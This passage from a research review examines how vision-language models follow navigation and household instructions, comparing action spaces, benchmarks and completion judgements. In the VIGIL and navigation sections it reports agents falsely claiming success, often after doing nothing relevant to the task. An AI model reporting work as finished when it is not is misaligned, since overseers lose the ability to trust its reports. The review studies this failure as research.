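"Literal" also has a narrower meaning in the developers' guides than it does for route instructions. In Anthropic's example, Opus 4.8 is told to format one section of a document and will not format the others unless the user asks. Formatting the others would be an additional task, whereas crossing the street is a step in the task the speaker did mention. Similarly, a coding agent that never edits a file without permission still has to open the file it was told to edit, and it doesn't need to be told to open it. A model could be very strict about additional tasks and still take every step that a task requires.

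By Anthropic's account, a model can read instructions literally and still handle unclear requests well. Anthropic writes in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 handles ambiguity better than its predecessor. A later model, Claude Fable 5, sometimes takes actions that no one requested, such as drafting an email, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask the user a question, and warns that it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

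These guides are good evidence that developers notice literal behaviour and can change how much of it there is. However, they contain no measurements of it and mostly concern writing, coding and office work, so they do not establish how a model will act when it controls a robot.

### Stating the steps and taking them

A model might be able to explain how to turn right across a street and still not do it. To test this directly, researchers could ask the model to write out the steps, then put it at the corner and compare its actions with its list. Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor any of the other studies of unstated meaning or requirements made this comparison.

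*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) examines a fairly close case in a different setting, the gem maze from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' work, in which an assistant fetches keys for a person. In one of its 20 problems, the person asks for "a red key for this door", but two red doors block the way to the gem. An assistant that understood the goal would bring two keys rather than the one it was literally asked for.

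The assistant was scored separately on whether it identified the person's goal and whether it wrote a correct plan. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o identified the goal in 10 of the 20 problems but wrote a correct plan in only 5. With seven worked examples and extra rules, including one to infer the goal even when the instruction was unclear, it identified 17 goals and wrote 15 correct plans. The 52 human participants, who had the same information as in the basic prompt, identified the goal 80% of the time and planned correctly 71% of the time. Even people did not always plan correctly when they understood the goal, but the gap between the two scores was much larger for GPT-4o with the basic prompt, at 25 percentage points compared with 9. The test covered only written plans, which a robot would still have to carry out.

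In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had seven VLMs play video games from the 1990s using only images of the screen. In a Zelda game, all the models noted that the way out of the first room was a door at the bottom of the screen. They then pressed "down" repeatedly, even when the character first had to move sideways to reach the door. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", a term from earlier research.

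The models may have had less of the necessary information than the name implies. Walking to the door requires knowing the character's position as well as the door's, and the same models often misread the screen. But the mistake resembles the turning error. In both cases, the model seems to pick the action whose name best matches the description ("down" for a door at the bottom, "rotate right" for a right turn) and skip the movement needed to make that action work.

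## How do the available actions change what an instruction requires?

A model can only carry out an instruction with the actions it is given, and designers divide movement in different ways. A turn that takes one choice in one simulator can take dozens in another. An action called "right" may rotate the robot slightly or turn it to face the opposite way, and some action lists may not include one.

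### The same turn in 5 actions, 86 or 1

Suppose a turn requires 20 metres of travel and a 90-degree rotation, like the one across the 20-metre street. Zhuang and colleagues' robot moves in 5-metre steps and rotates 90 degrees at a time, so it takes five actions before the completion claim. Zhou and colleagues used much smaller movements, which are standard in simulated buildings where the agent can stand anywhere. Each forward step covers 0.25 metres and each rotation 15 degrees, so the same turn takes 80 steps and 6 rotations, or 86 actions.

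Many other tests use a graph of panoramas, a network of fixed points with a 360-degree photograph at each one. The agent chooses a neighbouring point and the simulator moves it there. If the graph linked the near corner directly to the far corner, crossing the street would take a single choice. The agent would not need to turn as a separate step, because it sees in every direction and can next choose a point down the new street.

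| Action space | Actions for the turn | Where one "right" action leaves a robot at the near corner |
|---|---|---|
| 5-metre steps, 90-degree rotations | 5 | Near corner, facing east |
| 0.25-metre steps, 15-degree rotations | 86 | Near corner, facing 15 degrees east of north |
| Choice of neighbouring points | 1 | There is no such action |

More actions do not necessarily require more decisions, because a model may be able to send several actions in one call. Zhou and colleagues let their models send up to 50, so two calls would be enough for all 86 actions in the turn. In practice, the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.9 actions per call, counting calls in which they only looked around. At that rate, the turn would take between 22 and 48 calls. It would also use 86 of the 500 actions allowed in a run. None of these models had to make such a long turn, because the indoor routes average 9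 metres, less than half the width of the street in the example.

A model told to "turn right" might match the words to one action on its list, or it might take them to mean a right-angle rotation on the spot. In Zhuang and colleagues' simulator, where each rotation is 90 degrees, both mistakes produce one rotation and a stop. Smaller rotations can separate them. When each rotation is 15 degrees, a model that matches words to actions stops after one, while a model that interprets the words as a right angle rotates six times. Zhou and colleagues attribute none of the 18 failed runs they analysed to a single 15-degree turn. But those runs all came from Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models, and the prompt included six left turns in a row as an example of how to look around.

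A physical robot may not turn by the number of degrees it is commanded to. When Zhou and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 steer a four-legged robot out of a laboratory and along its corridor, one command to turn about 90 degrees rotated the robot by only about 11. The program reported the commanded movement instead of the actual one, and the robot continued in the wrong direction until someone stopped it.

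The best step size depends on the task. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) had VLMs control robot arms through a short list of small movements. Reducing each movement from 2 centimetres to 1 raised the success rate on stacking blocks and inserting pegs from 60% to 82%, with no change to the model. In ordinary picking and placing, the robot often ran out of time when it could use only small steps, and it overshot when it could use only large ones. A robot that crosses streets in 5-metre steps needs few decisions but has little control over exactly where it stops.

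### Turning right without choosing "right"

In Touchdown, a widely used street simulator, an agent could correctly follow an instruction to turn right without choosing the RIGHT action. *VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem. Touchdown links 29,641 Google Street View panoramas of lower Manhattan into a graph, and the agent can choose FORWARD, LEFT, RIGHT or STOP. RIGHT rotates it on the spot until it faces the next street leading away from that point. FORWARD moves it to the next point, and the simulator then rotates it to face the outgoing street closest to its previous heading, which may already complete the turn.

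This automatic rotation sometimes makes the turn for the agent. At one intersection, the agent arrives with a heading of 20 degrees. The street on the right leaves at 50 degrees and the street ahead at 345 degrees, so they are 30 and 35 degrees from the agent's heading, respectively. The simulator therefore points the agent to the right. To follow "turn right at the intersection", the agent has to choose FORWARD four times and never choose RIGHT.

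An agent that follows the instruction literally can go wrong. At a T-junction, the simulator may already have pointed the agent down the street on the right, and choosing RIGHT then turns it back the way it came. In the middle of a block, where the only other way out is backwards, LEFT and RIGHT both turn the agent around.

Schumann and colleagues removed the automatic rotation and redefined LEFT, RIGHT and FORWARD at intersections. RIGHT now selects the rightmost of the streets ahead, LEFT the leftmost, and FORWARD the middle one. They also added a TURN AROUND action. When they retrained an older navigation model in the changed simulator, the share of routes it completed rose from 14.9% to 19.1% on one test set and from 30.3% to 32.5% on another. The route instructions were the same, so the way the old actions worked had caused even a model trained with them to fail on some routes.

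After this change, matching "turn right" to RIGHT is correct, as long as the agent does it at the intersection and then moves forward. This matching works because the graph has no separate points for the four corners of an intersection, so an agent that takes the correct street can't end up on the wrong side of it, though it can still take the wrong street. The simplification removes the step that Zhuang and colleagues' models often left out.

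The task remained hard even with clearer actions. GPT-4 was given two worked examples, and it received short text descriptions of landmarks and intersections instead of images. It completed only 23% of routes on the easier of two development sets, although it made the correct choice at 70% of the key points (the start, the intersections and the destination). The routes average about 40 steps, so an agent has many chances to make a mistake it can't undo.

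### Do the names of actions mislead models?

A model that rotates once and stops may have matched "turn right" to the single action whose name is most like it. If so, the error comes partly from the designer's choice of action names, and different names might prevent it.

The action names in Zhuang and colleagues' prompt only partly match the instruction to turn right. The action for turning right is "Rotate_right", but the list also contains "Move_right", which shifts the robot 5 metres sideways. A model that looked only for the word "right" would find two matches. If models consistently choose the rotation, they are probably using the meaning of "turn" and not just matching spelling.

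No one appears to have tested the hypothesis on route instructions by renaming the actions. The closest experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who renamed six movements of a robot arm. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to put a block or a banana on a plate under four conditions, with 20 attempts in each:

- The actions had meaningful names, and the prompt explained what each one did.
- The actions had meaningful names but no explanation.
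- The actions had arbitrary symbols for names, and the prompt explained what each one did.
- The actions had arbitrary symbols and no explanation, so the model had to try them and compare the images before and after.

Arbitrary symbols with explanations worked almost as well as meaningful names with explanations. Meaningful names alone were usable but less efficient. With arbitrary symbols and no explanations, the model succeeded once in 20 attempts and identified only 23% of the symbols correctly, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing among six movements.

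Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on the written explanations of the actions, and that the names mainly give it a useful first guess. Zhuang and colleagues also explain every action in their prompt, and their model replies with numbers instead of names. Changing "Rotate_right" to an arbitrary symbol might therefore make little difference, because the model could still learn from the explanation that the action rotates the robot to the right.

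But the experiment tested only whether models need good names. It didn't test whether a familiar name can mislead them, because an instruction to put a block on a plate doesn't mention moving left or down and so contains no verb for the model to match to an action. A direct test would put a model at a street corner with the same instruction and the same permitted movements, and change only how the prompt names and explains those movements. For example, the prompt could list the rotation as "Action B: changes the compass heading by 90 degrees clockwise". If the model then crossed the street more often, that would show that the original wording was part of the problem.

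Designers have good reason to keep actions close to ordinary language. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of connecting trained models to actions, across five environments and 114 tasks, in *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions*. When the actions formed a fixed list, models performed best if the actions matched the meanings of words they could already produce. This closeness to language could also make an action easier to confuse with an instruction.

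A system can also avoid the problem by having no action for turning. In *Ground then Navigate*, Jain, Chhangani and colleagues (2023) built such a system for a simulated car. Given the command "take a right turn from the intersection", it marks an area of road in the camera image, and a separate planner drives there. If the turn isn't visible yet, the model marks an area on the way and updates it as the car moves. To collect training data, people drove the same car by clicking on the road, averaging only about two clicks per command.

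With this design, the model chooses a place instead of a movement. It can still mark the wrong place, but it can't carry out half of the turn by rotating on the spot. Jain, Chhangani and colleagues chose this design because a short list of movements can't express commands such as "park between the two cars". They did not compare it with a version that used turning actions, so their results do not show how many mistakes it prevents.

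### One model with two action spaces

In *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models*, Kåsene and Lison (2025) compared two action spaces by fine-tuning a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, separately for each. They trained both versions to imitate the correct routes in Room-to-Room, a standard collection of 21,567 written directions for routes through 90 photographed buildings.

The low-level version receives one forward view. It can rotate 30 degrees left or right, move to the point nearest the centre of its view, or stop. The panoramic version receives a view in all directions and a numbered list of the neighbouring points, with a picture, an angle and a distance for each. It can choose a number from the list or stop.

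| Result in buildings the model had not seen | Low-level actions | Panoramic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions per correct route | 13.4 | 6.0 |
| Single actions chosen correctly | 73% | 73% |
| Whole routes with every action correct | 3% | 15% |
| Routes completed on the test set | 26% | 41% |

The two versions were equally likely to choose the correct next action when Kåsene and Lison placed them on the correct route, but the panoramic version completed far more routes. The length of the sequences could explain much of this. If each action has a 73% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of getting a whole route right is:

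0.73⁶ = 15% for six actions

0.73¹³ = 2% for thirteen actions

The calculated values are very close to the measured 15% and 3%. The calculation is less useful for the share of routes completed, because an agent can leave the correct path and still reach the goal. But the calculation shows how splitting the same movement into smaller actions can lower a score even when the model is no worse at choosing each action.

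A tendency to read "turn right" literally is unlikely to explain the gap. Both versions had trained on thousands of correct routes, and in the low-level routes, a right-angle turn takes three rotations and is usually followed by a move. The low-level version therefore had plenty of evidence that one instruction can require several actions. Its completion rate was still 15 percentage points lower, so small actions can make routes harder for a model to complete even if it understands the words.

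The panoramic version also listed which directions were open and how far away each point was, while in the low-level version the agent had to rotate to look for a way through. Kåsene and Lison could not separate the benefit of this wider view from that of needing fewer actions. Fried, Hu and colleagues found a similar gap of about 12 points in 2018 with an older type of network, so the advantage is not specific to one model.

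In a smaller experiment with the low-level version, Kåsene and Lison removed the simulator's automatic rotation. Before each move, the simulator had been turning the agent to face the next point and adding this rotation to the model's history. Success rose from 25% to 29% after the change. As with the Street View simulator, the agent did better without rotations it had not chosen, but a difference of 4 points between two trained models could be due to chance.

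### Choosing a place instead of a movement

Zhou and colleagues compared actions that are movements with actions that are places, using much stronger models and no navigation training. They first tested fourteen models with primitive actions (forward, left, right and stop) on 100 routes from R2R-CE, a version of Room-to-Room in which the agent can stand anywhere. Each model had one forward-facing camera. The program did not report collisions, so the model had to request a new image to find out whether the robot had moved.

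Success rates ranged from 38% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 83% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 94% for the human tester. The best models can therefore combine 15-degree rotations and 25-centimetre steps well enough to complete most indoor routes, although the list includes a "turn right" action that they could likewise match one-to-one with an instruction.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the primitive actions with waypoints for twelve models, including some not in the first test. A separate trained program uses depth images to find up to five places the robot could walk to and marks them with numbered circles. The model sees views to the left, front, right and back, and picks a number. The robot then turns towards that place and walks there.

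| Model | Success with primitive actions (%) | Success with waypoints (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 43 | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7 | 44 | +37 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.3 | 53 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 67 | +21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0 | 59 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3 | 60 | +8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 | 65 | +9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.7 | 73 | +16.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 69 | +0.7 |
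| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | 70 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 | +1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 81 | −2.0 |

Waypoints helped every model that scored below 60% with primitive actions and made almost no difference to the others. Most of the waypoint scores come from a single run of 100 routes, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. This margin is small compared with the gains of the two smallest Qwen models, but it makes the exact size of most other gains uncertain.

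The pattern fits the idea that weaker models match words to movements, because a model that has to choose a place can't respond to "turn right" by only rotating. But waypoints also simplify much of the rest of the task. The model no longer has to estimate how far to walk, so a model that understood every instruction perfectly but judged distances badly would improve too. The program has also already looked for places the robot can reach, and each run takes fewer decisions, with Haiku 5.5 making less than half as many calls.

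Zhou and colleagues note that the waypoint version changes the view as well as the actions. Another of their tests, which helps separate the two effects, kept the primitive actions but gave the models extra tools, including a map and a free look in all four directions. Haiku 5.5's success rate rose only from 49% to 51%, compared with 59% for waypoints, so a wider view may not account for most of the improvement with waypoints. This evidence is weak because the model could ignore the tools and they ran this version only once.

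In another condition, the models could use both waypoints and primitive actions. Opus 5 reached 78%, compared with about 70% with either alone, and Opus 5.5 rose to 85.7%. Haiku 5.5 reached only 51%, less than with waypoints alone. Stronger models seem to benefit from choosing between a long walk and a small adjustment, while a weaker model may do better without that choice.

The program scored only the final position on these indoor routes, so the results do not show how often a model rotated at the right place but failed to walk on. The nearest comparison on city streets is Zhuang and colleagues' hybrid agent, in which a path planner handled movement for GPT-4o. It closed 27% of the distance to the destination, compared with 16% for GPT-4o alone, but completed no more of the subtasks. A planner that carried out whole turns should have helped more if partial turns were the main obstacle,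 but many of these runs probably ended before the first turn, where the planner would have helped most.

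## How does an agent decide that an instruction is finished?

If a robot rotates once at the near corner and reports that it has turned, its completion claim is wrong. The model may have read the words too literally, or it may have understood that the robot had to cross the street but wrongly judged that it had already crossed. Models often make false completion claims, even in tasks whose wording leaves little to misread.

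### What a correct claim depends on

An agent needs some idea of the end state to judge whether it has finished. For the turn across a 20-metre street, the robot should end up at the far corner, facing east. The agent has to compare what it sees now with that end state. It also has to track its progress, because a single camera image may not show whether the robot has already crossed.

In SimWorld-MMNav, the expected view shows the end state, the running summary records progress, and the comparison relies on what the model writes about the images. Any of these can fail on its own. A model might expect to end up at the near corner, take "turned right" in its summary to mean the whole turn, or mistake two similar street views for the same one.

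A model that reads an instruction literally is wrong about the end state the instruction calls for. If it takes "turn right" to mean one rotation, then under that reading it is correct to report completion after one rotation. Better memory would not help, and better visual perception would help only if the expected view made the model reconsider what the words meant.

The value of the comparison also depends on what the model believed beforehand. Suppose a model judges that the views match 95% of the time when the robot is at the far corner, and 60% of the time when it is at the near corner, where many of the same buildings are visible. These numbers are invented. If the model starts out thinking that the turn is equally likely to be finished or unfinished, a match raises the probability that it is finished to:

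(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.61

A model that interprets the instruction as including a crossing might start with a probability of 0.1 that it has finished, and the same match would raise this only to 0.15. A model that interprets "turn" as a rotation might start at 0.9 and end up at 0.93. The check is too weak to change either estimate much, so the first model still has good reason to look for a missing step, while the second is almost certain that it has finished.

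### VIGIL: one score for the task, another for the report

Most tests of embodied agents give the same failing mark to an agent that never completes a task and one that completes it without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures with a benchmark called VIGIL.

It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with 125 of each of eight kinds. Four kinds are short, and each tests one ability: pointing to an object, walking up to an object in view, finding an object out of view, or reporting whether something is on or off, open or closed. The other four combine these abilities, for example by asking the robot to find a fridge and open it.

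At each step, the model receives one first-person image and a text history of up to 20 turns, but not the earlier images. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by picking a point in the image, or make a report. The simulator gives no feedback on whether an action worked, so the model cannot copy a success message into its report.

Making a report is the only way for the model to end an episode. Otherwise the episode stops when the steps run out, after 5 to 40 depending on the task, or when the model has made too many invalid actions. A report contains a status, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", and a short justification. A program compares the status with the true state of the simulated house and gives two scores:

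W = 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if W = 1, the last action is a report, and the report matches the final state; and 0 otherwise

If a model switches on a lamp as instructed and then wanders until it runs out of steps, W is 1 and B is 0. The average of W − B over all episodes is the share of episodes in which the model met the goal but did not correctly report it.

Chen, Fang and colleagues compared 20 models and analysed ten in detail. The fourth column of the table shows how often a model made a report in the episodes where it did not meet the goal. The last column shows how often it made no report in the episodes where it met the goal.

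| Model | W (%) | B (%) | Made a report when goal not met (%) | Made no report when goal met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 15.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 61.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 42.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 30.7 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 | 21.3 | 29.8 | 19.0 |
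| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 91.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 50.4 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B met the goal almost equally often, at 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao correctly reported 92% of the goals it met and InternVL only 44%, so their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. Similarly, the version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons at length before acting met fewer goals than the ordinary version but correctly reported more of them.

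### Reporting too soon or not at all

GPT-5.4 made a false report in 54% of all episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 70%. By contrast, 66% of InternVL's episodes ran out of steps without a report.

A false report can be a premature claim of success or some other wrong status. Premature claims of success made up 650 of Claude Sonnet 4's roughly 700 false reports, but only 302 of GPT-5.4's about 540. One small model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, scored zero on B in the on-or-off and open-or-closed tasks because it only answered "success" or "fail". B scores this failure to use the report format the same as a mistaken judgement.

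Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the premature success claims came when the robot was no closer to its target and had changed nothing relevant to the task. An example would be a robot that was told to walk to an object but only rotated on the spot before claiming success. Chen, Fang and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the state of the task, or may report success as a default way to end the episode, whatever it has seen. Their data cannot separate these explanations, but either could produce a false claim at a street corner even if the model had read the instruction correctly.

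The difference between W and B would not reveal that claim, because a robot that rotates and then reports that it has turned has not reached the far corner, so both scores are 0.

VIGIL's walking tasks, which come closest to navigation, show the same limitation. The robot starts with its target in view and has 12 steps to get within 1.5 metres of it. GPT-5.4 got there in 24.8% of episodes and correctly reported it each time, so its W and B are identical. But across all tasks, it made a report in 86% of the episodes where it had not met the goal, so it probably stopped short of many targets. InternVL reached the target in 57.6% of the walking tasks and correctly reported this in only 18.4%.

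When models reported correctly, they did so within one or two steps of meeting the goal, on average, so slow recognition does not seem to be the main problem. InternVL met the goal in 399 episodes but made no report in 201 of them, mostly because it kept navigating. Chen, Fang and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every episode had ended with a report of success. B rose from 17.4% to 29.1% for InternVL and from 18.9% to 28.9% for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-32B, but fell for the other eight models.

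Like the SimWorld-MMNav prompt, the VIGIL prompt warns against finishing too soon. It states that seeing an object, being near it or attempting an action is not enough to report success. Chen, Fang and colleagues removed two such warnings and reran 20 versions of open-weight models. W changed by at most 3.5 percentage points and B by at most 4.8, and the largest change in B was an improvement. General warnings therefore seem to make little difference to these models. Chen, Fang and colleagues did not repeat the test on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4, which made the most false reports of the ten models in the table.

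VIGIL tests household tasks and contains no turns at intersections. The models it tested are no longer the newest, and requiring a written report may cause mistakes that a simple stop action would not. The results still show that completing a task and recognising its completion are separate abilities, and that a model can be much better at one than the other.

### Telling the robot when it is blocked

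A model might finish badly only because it wastes its steps on obstacles. To test this, Chen, Fang and colleagues gave the ten models two extra signals after each action. One indicated whether an object was too far away for the robot to act on, and the other whether something had blocked the robot's path. Neither revealed whether the task was complete. The table shows the changes for five of the models, in percentage points.

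| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Four of the ten models gained at least 12 points in B, and all four were already fairly good at reporting the goals they met. The other six gained at most 3 points, which could be partly chance.

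Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 10.8 steps per episode, up from 6.8, and made far fewer false reports, but it made hardly any more correct ones. InternVL ran into obstacles less often, 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it failed to make a report about as often as before.

These signals would help even less with a turn across a street. If the robot rotated at the near corner without crossing, the rotation would succeed and nothing would block the robot, so both signals would stay off. The robot would need to know that it had not crossed, which it cannot learn from information about failed actions.

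### When navigation agents stop

Stopping in the wrong place is also common in navigation. In *Uni-LaViRA*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a zero-shot agent in which one VLM chooses a direction, a second marks a target in the camera image, and an ordinary path planner moves the robot there. They ran it 1,800 times across six benchmarks, which included indoor routes, object searches, questions about buildings and drone flights. They sorted the failures as follows.

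| Failure | Number | Share of failures (%) | Average distance from goal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early at a wrong target | 319 | 45.8 | 11.0 |
| Reached the goal but did not stop there | 172 | 24.7 | 3.7 |
| Gave a wrong answer to a question | 136 | 19.5 | Not given |
| Came close but stopped short | 48 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Wandered and got lost | 22 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

A program sorted the failures using distances and path lengths, so the labels describe where the agent ended up but not why. Ding and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the early stops: the model misread the instruction, fixed on the wrong landmark, or relied on a mark on the wrong object. Only the first is a misreading of the instruction. The counts are incomplete, since the published success rates imply about 767 failures and the table covers 697.

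The agent stopped early this often despite having two safeguards. Before stopping, it could use a "double check" action, which asked the same model to verify that it had reached the goal. It also kept a checklist of the instruction's steps, and the program rejected any step the model marked complete without noting a supporting observation. Ding and colleagues added the checklist because an earlier version often stopped at the first landmark it matched. However, a model that mistakes one corner for another can easily note a supporting observation, and it may repeat the mistake when asked to check.

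Smaller models can also fail by never deciding to stop. Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *VLN-MME*, analysed 131 errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found the agent going round in circles in 106 of them. It sometimes identified the target in its written reasoning, came very close to it, and still did not stop. It also circled near the target first in most of its successful runs. The prompt included the agent's past actions, and this history was rarely too long for the model to take in, so Zhao and colleagues blame poor use of the history rather than a lack of memory.

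Stronger models had trouble stopping too. In the same study, GPT-5 came within 3 metres of the goal on 57.5% of the step-by-step routes but finished there on only 38.5%.

Poor tracking of progress could explain both why one robot keeps circling and why another stops after one rotation. NavBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests progress estimation directly. Zhao and colleagues argue that it cannot separate a model's abilities from the effects of the prompts and planning around the model, because the benchmark uses only one agent design.

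In *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which has 760 tasks, the agent ends a task by choosing an action called EndTask. Otherwise, the task stops after 2g + 10 steps, where g is the number of actions in a human solution, so a six-action turn would have a limit of 22 steps. A program checks only the final state, so the main score is closer to VIGIL's W than to its B.

GPT-5.4 completed 6.6% of the everyday tasks in SpatialWorld, compared with 14.4% for the older GPT-5, but it took more direct paths when it succeeded. Its step efficiency, the number of steps a human took divided by the number the model took, averaged 0.745, compared with 0.587 for GPT-5. A model that ends tasks too soon would produce this pattern, because it would succeed mainly on tasks that need little exploration. GPT-5.4's many false reports in VIGIL are also consistent with this explanation. But Gao and colleagues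 calculate efficiency only from successful runs, so a model that was just worse at difficult tasks could have the same two scores.

### Stopping while still in doubt

An agent can also stop while uncertain whether it has finished. Zhou and colleagues examined 100 indoor runs by Claude Opus 5.5, of which 18 failed. The agent chose to stop in all 18, and in 11 of them it had more than 300 of its 500 actions left.

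In 15 of the 18 closing messages, the model wrote that it could not confirm it had arrived. In two it wrote that it had not reached the goal, and in only one did it claim success. In every message, it named the weak point of its own account. After a run that should have ended at a bathroom, the model wrote "I never actually saw a bathroom", but it had already stopped at a closed door with more than 400 actions left.

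These messages make a completion claim weaker evidence of what the model believed. STOP was the only action that ended a run, so the model had to use it whether it had finished, was giving up or was guessing. A robot that reports the end of a turn after one rotation might also be unsure, and its written reasoning could show this. VIGIL's "fail" status at least lets a model end an episode without claiming success.

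Zhou and colleagues sorted the 18 failures into four groups. In seven, the agent followed the wrong object or opening. In four, it searched farther and farther away, and in two, the robot got stuck. In the other five, the route was essentially right but the agent stopped at the wrong point.

Some of those five runs resemble a partly completed turn. In one, the agent stopped at a box on the wall at the entrance to a hallway, when it should have walked down the hallway to a door. In another, it stopped in front of an open doorway instead of going through to the doors beyond. All five ended between 3 and 4 metres from the goal, so they would have counted as successes if the success radius had been 4 metres instead of 3.

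In one of the runs where the robot got stuck, it walked but didn't make the right turn that the instruction required, the reverse of rotating without walking. It spent about 150 actions against closed glass and a sofa, then squeezed into a doorway and stopped there. The model may still have understood the turn, since it had used up much of its budget on obstacles that the program never reported.

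Opus 5.5 failed 44 times across two sets of route instructions. Zhou and colleagues attribute 15 of these failures to a wrong stopping place and another 15 to a wrong target or route. Separate sessions of Opus 5.5 did much of this sorting, and no one independently checked the results by hand, so the causes are less certain than the stops and closing messages, which are in the logs.

### Could a faulty finish judgement explain the turning error?

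A mistake about location or progress could produce the whole error even if the model reads the instruction correctly. The model might take the near corner for the far one, or rely on its own early note that it had "turned right". Zhuang and colleagues' agent chooses its actions without seeing the images, so it has little chance of catching either mistake.

The paper's own table of failures gives this explanation some support, since it lists a misunderstood summary as a cause as often as a misinterpreted turning pattern. On the published evidence, it remains possible that every robot that rotated once and stopped did so because it wrongly judged the instruction finished.

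This explanation does not show why a model would stop after one rotation in particular. A model that claims completion by default could do so before moving or after a few steps forward. If the models usually stopped just after the one movement the instruction names, the wording probably contributed. Zhuang and colleagues describe that pattern as frequent but do not publish the actions that preceded the claims of completion.

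The two causes can also work together. A short instruction may lead the model to expect the wrong end state, and the model may then miss the error because it compares the views poorly. Fixing either problem could be enough. A model that expected only a rotation but compared the views well could still notice that the robot was on the wrong corner. A model that compared them poorly but expected the right end state could doubt a match that came before the robot had taken a step.

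## How can a misread instruction be told apart from other failures?

When a robot rotates once and then claims to have finished, an experimenter can learn more about the cause by changing the words, the view or the history, one at a time, and checking whether the robot still stops after one rotation. The log alone doesn't establish the cause, because it only records what the robot did. The published table of turning failures doesn't establish it either, because it gives each failure a single label.

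### Five explanations for one rotation

Suppose the robot is at the near corner, the route continues from the far corner, and the instruction is "turn right at the intersection". The robot rotates once and claims completion. At least five explanations fit:

- **Literal reading:** the model takes "turn right" to mean one rotation.
- **Wrong match:** the model knows that it may have to cross, but mistakes the view from the near corner for the expected view.
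- **Misjudged distance:** the model believes that the robot has already walked far enough to be across the street.
- **Garbled history:** the running summary contains "turned right at the intersection", and the model takes this to mean that the whole subtask is done.
- **Weak influence of the words:** the model rotates because of what it sees or what it did before, and would have done much the same under another instruction.

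If the last explanation is correct, it is misleading to call the model too literal, since it hardly used the instruction at all.

A wrong match can come from either of two kinds of error that *SeeNav-Agent* (2025) distinguishes: perception errors, such as reporting an object that is not in view, and reasoning errors, such as misunderstanding how things are arranged in space.

The explanations predict different results when an experimenter corrects one part of the task.

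| Explanation | Spell out the steps | Replace the view with a correct text description | Correct the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | Robot crosses | Robot still stops, unless the description makes the model reconsider | Robot still stops |
| Wrong match | Robot still stops, unless the words make the model doubt the match | Robot crosses | Robot still stops |
| Misjudged distance | Robot still stops, unless the words give the number of steps | Robot crosses, if the description includes distances | Robot crosses only if the error came from the history |
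| Garbled history | Robot still stops, if the model trusts the summary | Robot may cross, if the description contradicts the summary | Robot crosses |
| Weak influence of the words | Little change | Unclear | Unclear |

Changing "right" to "left" in the instruction helps to distinguish a model that reads it literally from one that ignores the words. The first would rotate left once and stop, while the second would still rotate right.

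Each correction has to address only one possible cause of failure. "Walk 20 metres, then turn right" supplies both the missing step and the distance, so it would also help a model that reads well but judges distances badly. "Cross the street to the far corner, then turn right" supplies only the step. A text description that includes "you have not crossed yet" is partly an instruction, so the description should instead present the two views separately. A robot facing east at the near corner has the new street on its left, while the expected view from the far corner has it on the right. A model can find this mismatch by comparing the descriptions, without being told what to do about it.

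Some failures come from the test, not the agent. When Zhou and colleagues reviewed 63 failed object searches by Claude Opus 5.5, mostly with the help of models, they classed the target as visible in 39. The robot may have found an object that the dataset did not label, or looked at the right object from a position that the scoring rule did not accept. The test could also cause a turn to fail if the turn ends at a waypoint that neither the words nor the picture identifies.

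### Changing what the agent sees and remembers

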